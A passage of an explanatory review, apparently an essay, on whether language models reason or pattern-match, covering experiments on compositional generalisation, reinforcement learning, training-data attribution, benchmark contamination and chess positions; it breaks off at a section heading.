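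Substitution works badly when one symbol affects the answer in two ways. Suppose the rule is to add two numbers and then multiply the sum by the second number. The pairs 3, 4 and 2, 5 have the same sum, but the answers are 28 and 35. A learner can safely swap two pairs only if they share both the sum and the second number, which leaves far fewer swaps. Chang and colleagues built this double role into their random tables, and the network then failed to master the task even when trained on 50,000 of the 61,000 possible questions. A network with 1.5 billion weights did no better. Much longer training raised accuracy to 96%, but the network had learned many special cases instead of one general step, since its internal activity still represented the same middle symbol differently depending on the second symbol.

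The researchers also trained networks to write down each middle symbol before the answer, a minimal kind of written reasoning. The exponent for three-step questions fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and the data needed for questions with two, three and five steps then grew at almost the same rate. Writing the middle symbols turns a long question into a series of single lookups. When a symbol had two effects, this improved accuracy, but accuracy remained imperfect under training that was sufficient for ordinary two-step questions.

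### Tasks that have a rule to find

Most real tasks have more structure than random tables. A learner that finds the rules of addition can answer questions outside coverage, and Chang and colleagues don't count that as pattern matching. They suggest that pattern matching explains some failures of large models. For example, a model that has learned "B is a parent of A" often cannot infer "A is a child of B", and no swap leads from one statement to the other. But experiments with random tables cannot show how often a large model finds a rule when there is one. No one can yet compute coverage for ordinary text either, because the definition applies only to questions of a fixed length. For full-size models, researchers try to trace answers back to particular training documents.

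Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, gave their networks rule-based tasks in a test environment called DataAlchemy. A network receives a string of letters and a sequence of operations to carry out, and it writes out the string after each operation. One operation replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

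Networks trained from scratch were 100% correct on combinations of operations that appeared in their training data. They wrote a fully correct solution 0.01% of the time when the combination was new but the operations were familiar, and never when the combination included an operation missing from the training data.

One group of networks were trained on every pair of operations except "replace, then replace". When tested on that pair, they always did the first replacement correctly but then moved a letter instead of replacing again, following the most similar sequence in their training data. The 0.01% of final answers they got right were coincidences, because replacing and moving give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings. For example, both operations turn ANAN into NANA.

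Other networks were trained only on "replace, then move" and tested on "move, then replace". Their answers were all correct even though their written steps were all wrong, because they kept to the order they were trained on and these two operations give the same result in either order. Marking only the final answers would have given these networks full marks for a combination they had not carried out.

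Zhao and colleagues also changed the length of the strings. Networks trained only on four-letter strings got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong, and often added or dropped letters to bring the length back to four. Results improved when the researchers arranged the training text so that its effective length varied. In another test, they corrupted the questions by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. Accuracy for versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B fine-tuned on these tasks fell from 100% on clean questions to nearly zero at a noise level of 30%. This test is weaker evidence of pattern matching, because no solver can recover a deleted letter.

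The researchers conclude that written reasoning becomes "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. But their training data did little to make the networks learn the operations separately. Two operations form only four ordered pairs, and a network trained on three of them can fit the data just as well by learning each pair as a unit. The networks also recovered quickly once examples of the new combination made up around 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. That is too few examples to contain the answers for hundreds of thousands of strings, so the networks must already have learned most of what they needed.

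### More operations in more combinations

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) used six operations, each of which replaced the letters in a string according to its own random one-to-one table. They trained small networks on 80% of the possible sequences of operations of a given length and tested them on the rest. Networks that wrote the string after every operation were nearly perfect on the new sequences. Networks that gave only the final answer scored 0% at every length from two to six operations.

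This result contradicts a broad reading of DataAlchemy. Six operations form 36 ordered pairs, so even the networks with the shortest sequences practised about 29 combinations, compared with at most three in DataAlchemy. With that much variety, networks that wrote out their steps applied familiar operations in new combinations, but their accuracy fell when an operation appeared in positions where it had been rare in training, and when sequences were much longer or shorter than the practised ones.

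Networks without written steps seemed to do much better when Pruthi and colleagues switched to operations such as sorting letters or picking out the most frequent one. However, many sequences of these operations have the same effect. For example, sorting a string and then picking its most frequent letter gives the same result as picking the letter first and then sorting. Accuracy was 4% when no test sequence shared its effect with a training sequence, and 70% when all of them did. The researchers counted two sequences as sharing an effect if they gave the same output for as little as 1% of strings, so even a weak resemblance could help.

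Pruthi and colleagues found the same thing with real computer programs when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict what short programs would output. For most functions, the model's accuracy improved only if the fine-tuning data included a different program that did the same job, and disguising the function names did not change this. So even a test made up entirely of unseen programs can contain little that is new to the model.

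### Can reinforcement learning add a skill?

The networks described so far learned by imitating examples. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. They often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. As Qu (2026) recounts in *Primitives and Paths*, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning improved models' first attempts, but the original models often caught up when given many attempts. This suggests that the training only made rare successes more common.

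Yuan, Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model separate operations without showing it any combinations, and found that it learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. Other attempts have failed. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could solve individual arithmetic problems but not chains of them. Reinforcement learning helped it solve longer chains if it had first seen worked examples with two parts, and had no effect otherwise. In *OMEGA* (2025), which tests mathematical skills, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed problems that required both.

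Qu's own experiment suggests why the results conflict. It used three small pretrained models and two operations on strings of five digits. One operation moved the first digit to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Each problem required two to four operations, including both kinds. All the models in the table below could carry out each operation on its own almost perfectly. The figures are the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after reinforcement learning.

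| Practice before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

The training rewarded only fully correct solutions, so a model that failed every attempt at a problem got zero reward each time and learned nothing about which steps were better. Knowing the parts of a solution was not enough, because a model also had to produce a complete one occasionally. Gemma had also solved none of the test problems before training, yet it improved. When Qu checked the problems used for training, Gemma had solved 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes seem to have been enough to start the improvement.

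Qu's models had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before the experiment. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their model's training data. They pre-trained a model with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and they counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems of this length, reinforcement learning increased the share solved on the first attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had reported. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, the share of harder problems that it solved within 128 attempts rose by up to 42%. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not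 produce this improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the stories around the arithmetic, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Even when reinforcement learning included both settings, the network mastered the less familiar one only if its pre-training data had included that setting. The network went on to solve problems with as many as 20 operations when problems with only two operations in that setting made up 1% of the pre-training data, but not when they made up 0.1%.

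### Shortcuts that the training data never contained

In these experiments, reinforcement learning extended familiar methods to longer problems. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) examined whether it can also produce new ones. They object that Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which may have learned to combine operations during pretraining. To avoid this, they trained a network from scratch on an invented grammar with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into certain strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. For example, b can expand into dff, and dff can contract into b. The pretraining data contained only single expansions and contractions, one after another.

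In the reinforcement learning stage, the network had to contract a long string into one particular letter while writing at most 256 tokens, which was too few to make the contractions one at a time on the harder problems. Before this stage, the network had solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although they were harder than any it had seen during reinforcement learning.

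The network succeeded by taking shortcuts. For example, if ae contracts into c, and bc contracts into a, it could turn bae into a in a single step. No such step had appeared in pre-training, and the researchers could check each one against the grammar. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so invalid shortcuts could also have earned it, but most of the shortcuts the network adopted were valid. A network trained to imitate its own successful attempts produced many more invalid steps, because it also copied the mistakes in those attempts.

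The new method still depended on the pre-training data. Shortcuts emerged when that data contained runs of several contractions, and far fewer emerged when it contained just as many contractions but fewer runs.

The letters of the grammar are arbitrary, so each shortcut is a fixed string, and the network may just have memorised the replacements that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. They gave the logical operations meaningless names and taught the model to simplify one operation at a time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that required two kinds of shortcut. The model applied one kind correctly to all 20 test circuits and the other to all 22, with different variable names each time.

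Substituting one variable name for another could explain this success, but it explains a third shortcut less well. The model applied this shortcut correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, although no example had demonstrated it and no training problem had required it. The shortcut reduces "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X. An exclusive-or is true only when its two inputs differ, so the part in brackets is always false and can be dropped. Before reinforcement learning, the model had not used any shortcut that was missing from its examples. However, the same rule of logic may have appeared in Qwen3-4B's original training text, and renaming the operations makes the rule harder to recognise without removing it from the model's memory.

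## Tracing a model's answers to its training documents

For models trained on ordinary text, researchers who can read the training data use rougher measures than coverage. The simplest measure is how often the parts of a question appear in the data. Researchers then check whether the model does better on questions whose parts appear more often.

### Counting numbers in the training text

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) did this for arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI had published the model's training data, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text called the Pile. They counted how often each whole number appeared in the Pile, then put a few solved examples in the prompt and asked the model questions such as "What is 23 times 18?"

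They reasoned that a model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two numbers differed by more than 20 percentage points. They summarised such differences by subtracting accuracy on the least frequent 10% of terms from accuracy on the most frequent 10%. The table gives this gap for prompts with eight solved examples. In the first two rows, frequency means how often the question's first number appeared. In the others, it means how often the number appeared close to its unit, as in "5 years".

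| Task | Accuracy overall | Gap between frequent and rare terms |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 points |
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 points |
| Converting years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Converting decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 points |

Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times, so GPT-J was not failing because the numbers were missing from its training data. For multiplication, the gap grew to 86 points when the researchers counted how often the first number appeared near the correct answer. This would be expected if GPT-J recalled whole equations.

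Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and Razeghi and colleagues suggest that GPT-J learned this as a general rule. But GPT-J is right 99.6% of the time on this task, which leaves almost no room for a gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers, whatever method it uses. The small gap for addition is hard to interpret for the same reason.

*Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models of different sizes, repeated the comparison and found that the link between frequency and accuracy appeared only in the larger models. Increasing model size did not make the models less sensitive to frequency, although the smallest ones may have been too weak at the tasks to show any pattern.

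### A cipher test on a reasoning model

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that a program trained to predict the next word should do better when the task is common and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if neither changes the steps required.

One of their tests uses shift ciphers, which move every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" The thirteen-place shift, which Zhao and colleagues also used in DataAlchemy, is common online because people use it to hide puzzle hints. A twelve-place shift is rare but takes almost the same work.

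In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave these tests to o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable ones. The decoding procedure is the same for both, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference.

However, a careful person would probably show the same pattern. Someone who decodes a sentence as "the cat sat on the mqt" will notice the slip and correct it, but couldn't do so if the message were an unlikely string of words. The result shows that the likelihood of the text affected o1's answers, but o1 may have used likelihood to supplement a decoding procedure, not replace it. The 47% suggests that o1 did use such a procedure, because a model could hardly guess or remember an improbable message.

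How common a task was affected o1's performance less than that of five earlier models. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer request, with 99.9%. Differences between common and rare tasks appeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the messages were less probable, it decoded a thirteen-place shift cipher better than a twelve-place one. Part of the cipher difference may arise because shifting a letter thirteen places forwards or backwards gives the same result, so a solver cannot go in the wrong direction.

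Even when o1 was equally accurate on the common and rare versions of a task, it sometimes needed more written reasoning for the rare one. For example, it used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters. This looks more like following a procedure it had practised little than trying and failing to recall an answer, but OpenAI revealed only the length of the reasoning, so the researchers could not read it.

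### Searching for exact wording

Researchers need to search a model's training data to find out where a particular answer came from. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its Olmo models, and researchers can look up any phrase in it with a search engine called infini-gram.

Infini-gram lists every position in the text and sorts the list alphabetically by the words that follow. For "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is:

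- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

The two places where "the" occurs are now next to each other. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase belongs before or after that point, and discards the other half. Searching a list of 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 such steps.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) used this index to build *OLMoTrace*, a tool that compares a model's response with all its training data. For the largest Olmo 2 model, that is 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the data, keeps those made of the rarest words, and shows the source documents in about 4.5 seconds.

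In one example, an Olmo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME. One line of its solution calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10, and the tool found that exact line in the post-training data. This is weak evidence of recall, because the line is a textbook formula with ordinary numbers and the model still had to recognise that the problem required it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output.

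Exact search also misses documents that express the same content in different words. To find such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of the later Olmo 3 by meaning. They used a program that turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers, then had a language model judge the closest pairs. They covered nearly all the post-training data but only 1% of the pre-training data. Even so, they found an equivalent for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

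The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a collection of logic grids, in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3 Instruct, a version without long written reasoning. The developers have since corrected this. Before the researchers trained it further, that model solved only 36.9% of the ZebraLogic puzzles. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer without necessarily showing it to the model, so a puzzle can be in the training data without the model memorizing its solution.

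### Pairs of phrases and single tokens

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, looked for documents that link a question to its answer. They paired phrases from each question with related phrases from the answer, and estimated from the training data how strongly one predicts the other:

P(answer phrase, given question phrase) = count of both in one document ÷ count of the question phrase

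If "tallest mountain" occurred 10,000 times, and "Mount Everest" was in the same document 4,000 times, the estimate would be 0.4. The researchers then tested whether a model gave higher probabilities to answer phrases with higher estimates. They call the rank correlation between the probabilities and the estimates "distributional memorisation". Most of their models came from the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion weights.

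The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. It was weaker for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and shrank as models grew. It was not statistically significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorisation for factual questions and on generalisation for reasoning.

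The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The Pythia models solved under 5% of the GSM8K problems, so there was little successful reasoning to explain. The researchers also define generalisation as a lack of correlation, but a model that wrote nonsense would show no correlation either.

Wang and colleagues' results for translation depended on what they compared. In all but the small models, translations were better for languages whose phrase pairs were more common in the Pile. However, frequency did not predict how a model ranked one phrase against another. On the other three tasks, performance also tended to rise with the number of phrase pairs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger amount of relevant data could have improved either the models' memory or their general skill.

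Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, applied a similar idea to each token of a model's written reasoning. They used a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which solved 82% of GSM8K. For each token, their method takes the model's 20 most probable candidates and checks whether the more probable ones also follow the preceding words more often in the training data. Two further scores compare the candidates with important words in the question and in the reasoning so far.

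In one case, the model was counting how often "pitanga", a fruit, occurred in a list, and it incorrectly wrote "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is frequent in the training data, and the token "5" had a score of 0.81 out of 1.

The researchers also rewrote the problems with larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82% to 25.6%. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than wrong ones in the original problems, but lower scores in the rewritten ones. The same preference for common continuations seems to help on familiar problems and cause errors on unfamiliar ones. But binary arithmetic with long numbers is also harder, so the fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model lacks a procedure for solving the problems.

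Li and colleagues report that local memorisation, meaning the influence of the immediately preceding words, led to as many as 67% of wrong tokens. This figure is the share of wrong tokens for which the score for preceding words was the highest of three scores. One score always has to be highest, so the figure does not by itself show that local memorisation caused those errors. Checking whether the scores can locate an error is a better test. Within faulty steps of the mathematics problems, the token with the highest score was wrong 40.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a token chosen at random.

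Recall sometimes worked better than written steps. The model capitalised book titles correctly 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 26.7% when it worked step by step.

### Why frequency alone proves little

Common questions may simply be easier. Small and round numbers, for example, are common in ordinary text and easy to multiply. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have an equivalent in Olmo's training data. A comparison of problems with and without an equivalent would therefore show a difference in accuracy even if the model didn't use the equivalents.

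Practice also helps learners that learn a general method. A child who understands multiplication still makes fewer mistakes in the five times table than in the seventeen times table. Razeghi and colleagues expected a model that can multiply to do equally well on 23 and 24, which is too strict a standard for a learner that makes errors. They made no causal claim and said that other factors might explain the correlation.

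Finding no correlation also proves little. The model may use a general procedure, but the test may have been too easy, or the researchers may have counted the wrong phrases.

Stronger tests keep the work constant, as the two ciphers nearly do, or change the training data and retrain the model. Retraining a large model for every document is far too expensive, so some researchers estimate the effect of retraining instead.

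### Estimating the effect of one document

An influence function estimates how adding or removing one training document would change a model's output. The method comes from statistics in the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made it fast enough for language models with up to 52 billion weights.

Training looks for the weights, written θ, that minimise the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. If one document z counted slightly more in that average, the best weights would shift a little. The influence of z on some output f, such as the logarithm of the probability of an answer, is:

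influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last term, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the loss on the document z. It lists how much the loss on z would rise if each weight increased slightly. The minus sign reverses the gradient's direction because training moves the weights to lower the loss.

The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, allows the weights to shift a lot in directions that the other documents barely constrain, but only a little in directions they constrain strongly.

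The first term, ∇f(θ), lists how much each weight affects the output, and the ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the training data has N documents, adding another copy of z changes f by about the influence divided by N. Removing a copy changes f by the same amount in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose a model with one weight predicts 99 numbers with a single value, and its loss is half the squared error. The best value is the average, say 10. If we add the number 110, the gradient of the loss on that number is 10 − 110 = −100. H is 1, and so is ∇f if the output is the value itself. The influence is therefore 100, and the predicted change is 100/99, or about 1.01. The average actually rises to 11, a change of 1.

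For a language model, the estimate is much rougher. The full Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so Grosse and colleagues approximate it, treat the layers as independent and leave out some types of weight. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the formula estimates the result of a small adjustment to the finished weights rather than of full retraining. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. If a model's general procedures are circuits of that kind, influence functions may not identify the documents they were learned from.

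They found that the influence on typical outputs was spread over many documents, which is evidence against the models recalling just a few. In larger models, the most influential documents had more in common with the output in ideas than in wording. But a document had almost no influence if it contained the key phrases from the question and answer in reverse order. This is consistent with the models' failure, mentioned earlier, to infer "A is a child of B" from "B is a parent of A".

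### Documents that show the method

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses influence functions to compare reasoning with factual recall. The study covers two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the data used to pre-train both.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the reasoning questions involved finding the slope of the line through two points. The other 20 were arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and simple equations to solve for x for the larger one. The models wrote out their steps. For each question, the researchers ranked all 5 million documents by their influence on the model's response, then searched the top-ranked documents for the answer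 and for descriptions of the method.

| What the top-ranked documents contained | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a factual question (top 500) | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| The answer to a reasoning question (top 500) | 2 questions | No questions |
| A method for calculating slopes (top 100) | 16 of 20 slope questions | 20 of 20 slope questions |

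In the two cases where the answer to a reasoning question turned up, its steps came from separate documents. The influential documents for slope questions included a short JavaScript program that computes (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1) and a multiple-choice exercise with the same formula as its answer.

Documents that ranked as influential for one slope question also tended to rank as influential for other slope questions with different numbers, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. To check whether similar wording was responsible, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. These mostly showed no correlation, although the format of the written steps explained some of the correlation between the original questions.

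Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the response. The researchers conclude that the models answered the reasoning questions by combining methods learned from many documents, rather than by retrieving the answers.

### How far the conclusion holds

Ruis and colleagues tested their version of the method by removing documents it ranked as influential from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-weight model and retraining it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of random documents. This supports the rankings, but they could not repeat the check for pre-training, the source of their main result.

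The missing answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a document outside the sample cannot rank highly. The researchers therefore searched part of the sample by keyword to see which answers it contained. They found results of individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For the slope questions and equations together, they found the results of three steps. The search may have missed others, but the comparison is mainly a test of whether the model recalls arithmetic steps. The sample may have contained few answers for the other two tasks.

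Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that the models relied on rare documents that the sample missed, because the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant and a model would hardly need rare documents for small subtractions and multiplications.

The opposite problem is more serious. A model could have memorised a fact such as 7 − 4 = 3 without any single document having much influence, because the fact probably occurs in so many documents that removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Mount Everest's height is also repeated all over the web, so frequent repetition doesn't always prevent a source from being found, but small sums are probably far more common.

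The models seem to have learned the sequence of steps from documents that demonstrate it, and they may also have recalled some of the small intermediate results. Using the slope formula on new numbers goes beyond pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it, because two slope questions with different numbers usually have different answers, so the model cannot swap one question for the other.

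This would count as problem-solving if the procedure also worked on cases unlike those in training, but Ruis and colleagues did not test that. They chose tasks on which the models were already at least 80% accurate, avoided answers with fractions, and restricted the equations to positive solutions. No question required the models to search for a method. The study is good evidence that language models can learn a method from text and apply it, but it does not show what they do when no familiar method fits.

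It also fits the frequency studies better than it may seem to. If models learn procedures from examples, they should perform better on tasks with more examples. Razeghi and colleagues and McCoy and colleagues observed this correlation.

### When the model writes its own training data

Cohere's two models were not reasoning models, and Ruis and colleagues traced their answers only to pre-training documents. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a reasoning model with 32 billion weights and publishes the data from every stage of its training, so researchers can trace the model's written reasoning to that data.

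Fine-tuning on worked solutions is the easiest later stage to trace, because people choose the examples in advance. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to such examples. Difficult mathematics and programming problems had the most influence on mathematical reasoning, while easy programming tasks helped most with programming. Ruis and colleagues had also found that code was unusually influential for mathematics, though it was overrepresented both among documents that made the models' responses more likely and among those that made them less likely.

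Reinforcement learning is harder to trace because the model learns from its own attempts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that standard methods assume the training data is fixed independently of the learner. If developers removed one successful attempt, the model would learn something slightly different and then write different attempts in every later round. *RL-IF* (October 2026) proposes a way to estimate these delayed effects instead of only the immediate one.

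*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether existing tracing methods can find a cause the experimenter already knows. Ten examples taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to respond to the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit by giving a bonus to some of the attempts that contained "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the attempts that had earned the bonus and retraining the model weakened the habit, while removing random attempts had no effect. A good tracing method should therefore give the highest rank to the attempts that earned the bonus.

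Across three training runs, 38% to 42% of the attempts that the methods ranked highest were true causes, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, which ignored "QZXBT", did about as well, matching or beating the best method in two of the three runs. The methods had identified the steps at which the model changed most, and these happened to include the rewarded attempts.

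Nautiyal next computed a gradient for each individual attempt. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one method scored 0.62 in one run, then 0.53 when the same model generated new attempts. Ruis and colleagues had partly guarded against the effect of gradient size by dividing each document's score by the size of its gradient before examining what the top documents contained.

In all three runs, the gradient for the token "QZXBT" pointed towards the habit that Nautiyal was trying to trace, but this signal was lost in the gradient for the whole response. A reasoning model's solution can be thousands of tokens long, and no single token marks a method of solving problems.

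## Chess positions sorted by how common they are

The developers of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot trace these models' answers to documents in it. Pleiss and colleagues instead use public records of chess games to estimate how well the training data covers a position. Every game starts from the same position, and masters have played the popular openings thousands of times, so a large model's training data almost certainly includes the positions that follow. But games soon diverge, and most possible positions have never occurred in any recorded game.

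The researchers simulated 50 games of strong chess and looked up every position in the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games between strong players. The database's coverage of these positions was high at first, fell quickly, and was lowest around move 30, when about 20 pieces were left on the board.

They then built three groups of 500 positions. The common positions are early ones that occur in at least 1,000 games in the database. For the random-play positions, each side made ten random legal moves from the start, and the researchers discarded any position that was in the database. Both sides still have nearly all their pieces, so these positions look like strange openings. For the random-placement positions, a program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares and kept only boards that the rules allow. Many of these could never arise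 in a real game.

### Scoring a move

The prompt gave each position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that describes the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for empty squares. The model had to name the best move and briefly justify it. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, then valued the position before and after the move. These values are in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The centipawn loss is the value that the move gives away:

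loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1,000)

If a player is 150 centipawns ahead before the move and 30 ahead after it, the loss is 120. A loss below 10 means the move was about as good as Stockfish's choice, and a loss well above 100 means it was a blunder. The researchers gave illegal moves the maximum loss of 1,000.

For comparison, a random-move baseline picked a legal move at random in each position. It shows how much a player who knew only the rules would lose. At the other extreme, Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program that learned by playing against itself, lost an average of 25 centipawns per move and made no illegal moves.

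| Model and reasoning setting | Illegal moves, %: common | Random play | Random placement | Average loss: common | Random play | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (no reasoning setting) | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning setting) | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | 0 | 0 | 12.4 | 9 | 70 | 287 |
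| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Models wrote each move in two notations. The GPT figures in the table use the start and end squares, such as e2e4, and the other figures use standard chess notation. The choice of notation makes little difference to the pattern.

Every model did worst on random-placement positions. Without reasoning, or with minimal effort, the GPT models did worse than the random-move baseline, except for GPT-5 in common positions. This is partly because the baseline is never penalized for illegal moves. GPT-5's legal moves at minimal effort lost about a quarter as much as the baseline's in common positions, but were no better than random moves in random-placement positions.

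Pleiss and colleagues also report that progress on unfamiliar positions is slowing. Average loss in random-placement positions fell by 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and by 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 at minimal effort. At moderate effort, however, GPT-5's average loss was only about a third of GPT-4o's.

### Why illegal moves are the stronger evidence

A good move may be harder to find in a strange position, for people as well as models. But the rules for legal moves are the same in every position, and checking a move against them takes no judgment. Pleiss and colleagues therefore consider the rise in illegal moves their most robust evidence that the models do not apply the rules reliably in unfamiliar positions.

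However, some positions test knowledge of the rules more than others. A player in check, meaning their king is under attack, must end the attack with their next move. The player to move was in check in 270 of the 500 random-placement positions, 17 of the random-play positions and only 2 of the common ones. Ignoring this rule would therefore barely affect a model's results on the common positions.

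Checks account for 57% to 97% of each model's illegal moves in random-placement positions. In one example, White is in check but has a pawn one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 at minimal effort captured a piece with a knight, but both moves left the king in check. Models also mishandle checks on more ordinary boards. GPT-5 at minimal effort made illegal moves in 11 of the 17 random-play positions with a check.

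Unfamiliarity still seems to matter when there is no check. In such positions, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves in standard notation rose from 32.7% with random play to 51.7% with random placement. GPT-5 at moderate effort, by contrast, had trouble almost only with checks. It made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random-placement positions with a check and 0.9% of those without.

The comparison between common and random-play positions mostly avoids the problem with checks. The two groups have similar amounts of material and numbers of legal moves, yet illegal moves rose from 0.2% in common positions to 8.2% in random-play positions for Gemini, and from 2.2% to 17.0% for Opus. This is better evidence that familiarity helps models follow the rules when they hardly reason. It isn't conclusive, because the common positions come from the first few moves of a game, when the pieces have had less time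 to get in each other's way. With moderate effort, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in either group.

Opus's 72.0% also depends on the test setup. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on random-placement positions reached the limit, compared with one on random-play positions and none on common positions. In all 201 cases, Opus had begun to reason in ordinary text instead of returning only the required fields. Its separate reasoning was switched off, so it apparently tried to work out the strange positions in the answer itself.

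The researchers counted a cut-off answer as illegal unless it contained a legal move. Without the cut-off answers, Opus's rate is 54.3%, but the remaining 300 positions may have been easier for it. If Opus had finished every answer, its rate could have been anywhere from about 33% to 73%.

### What more reasoning did for GPT-5

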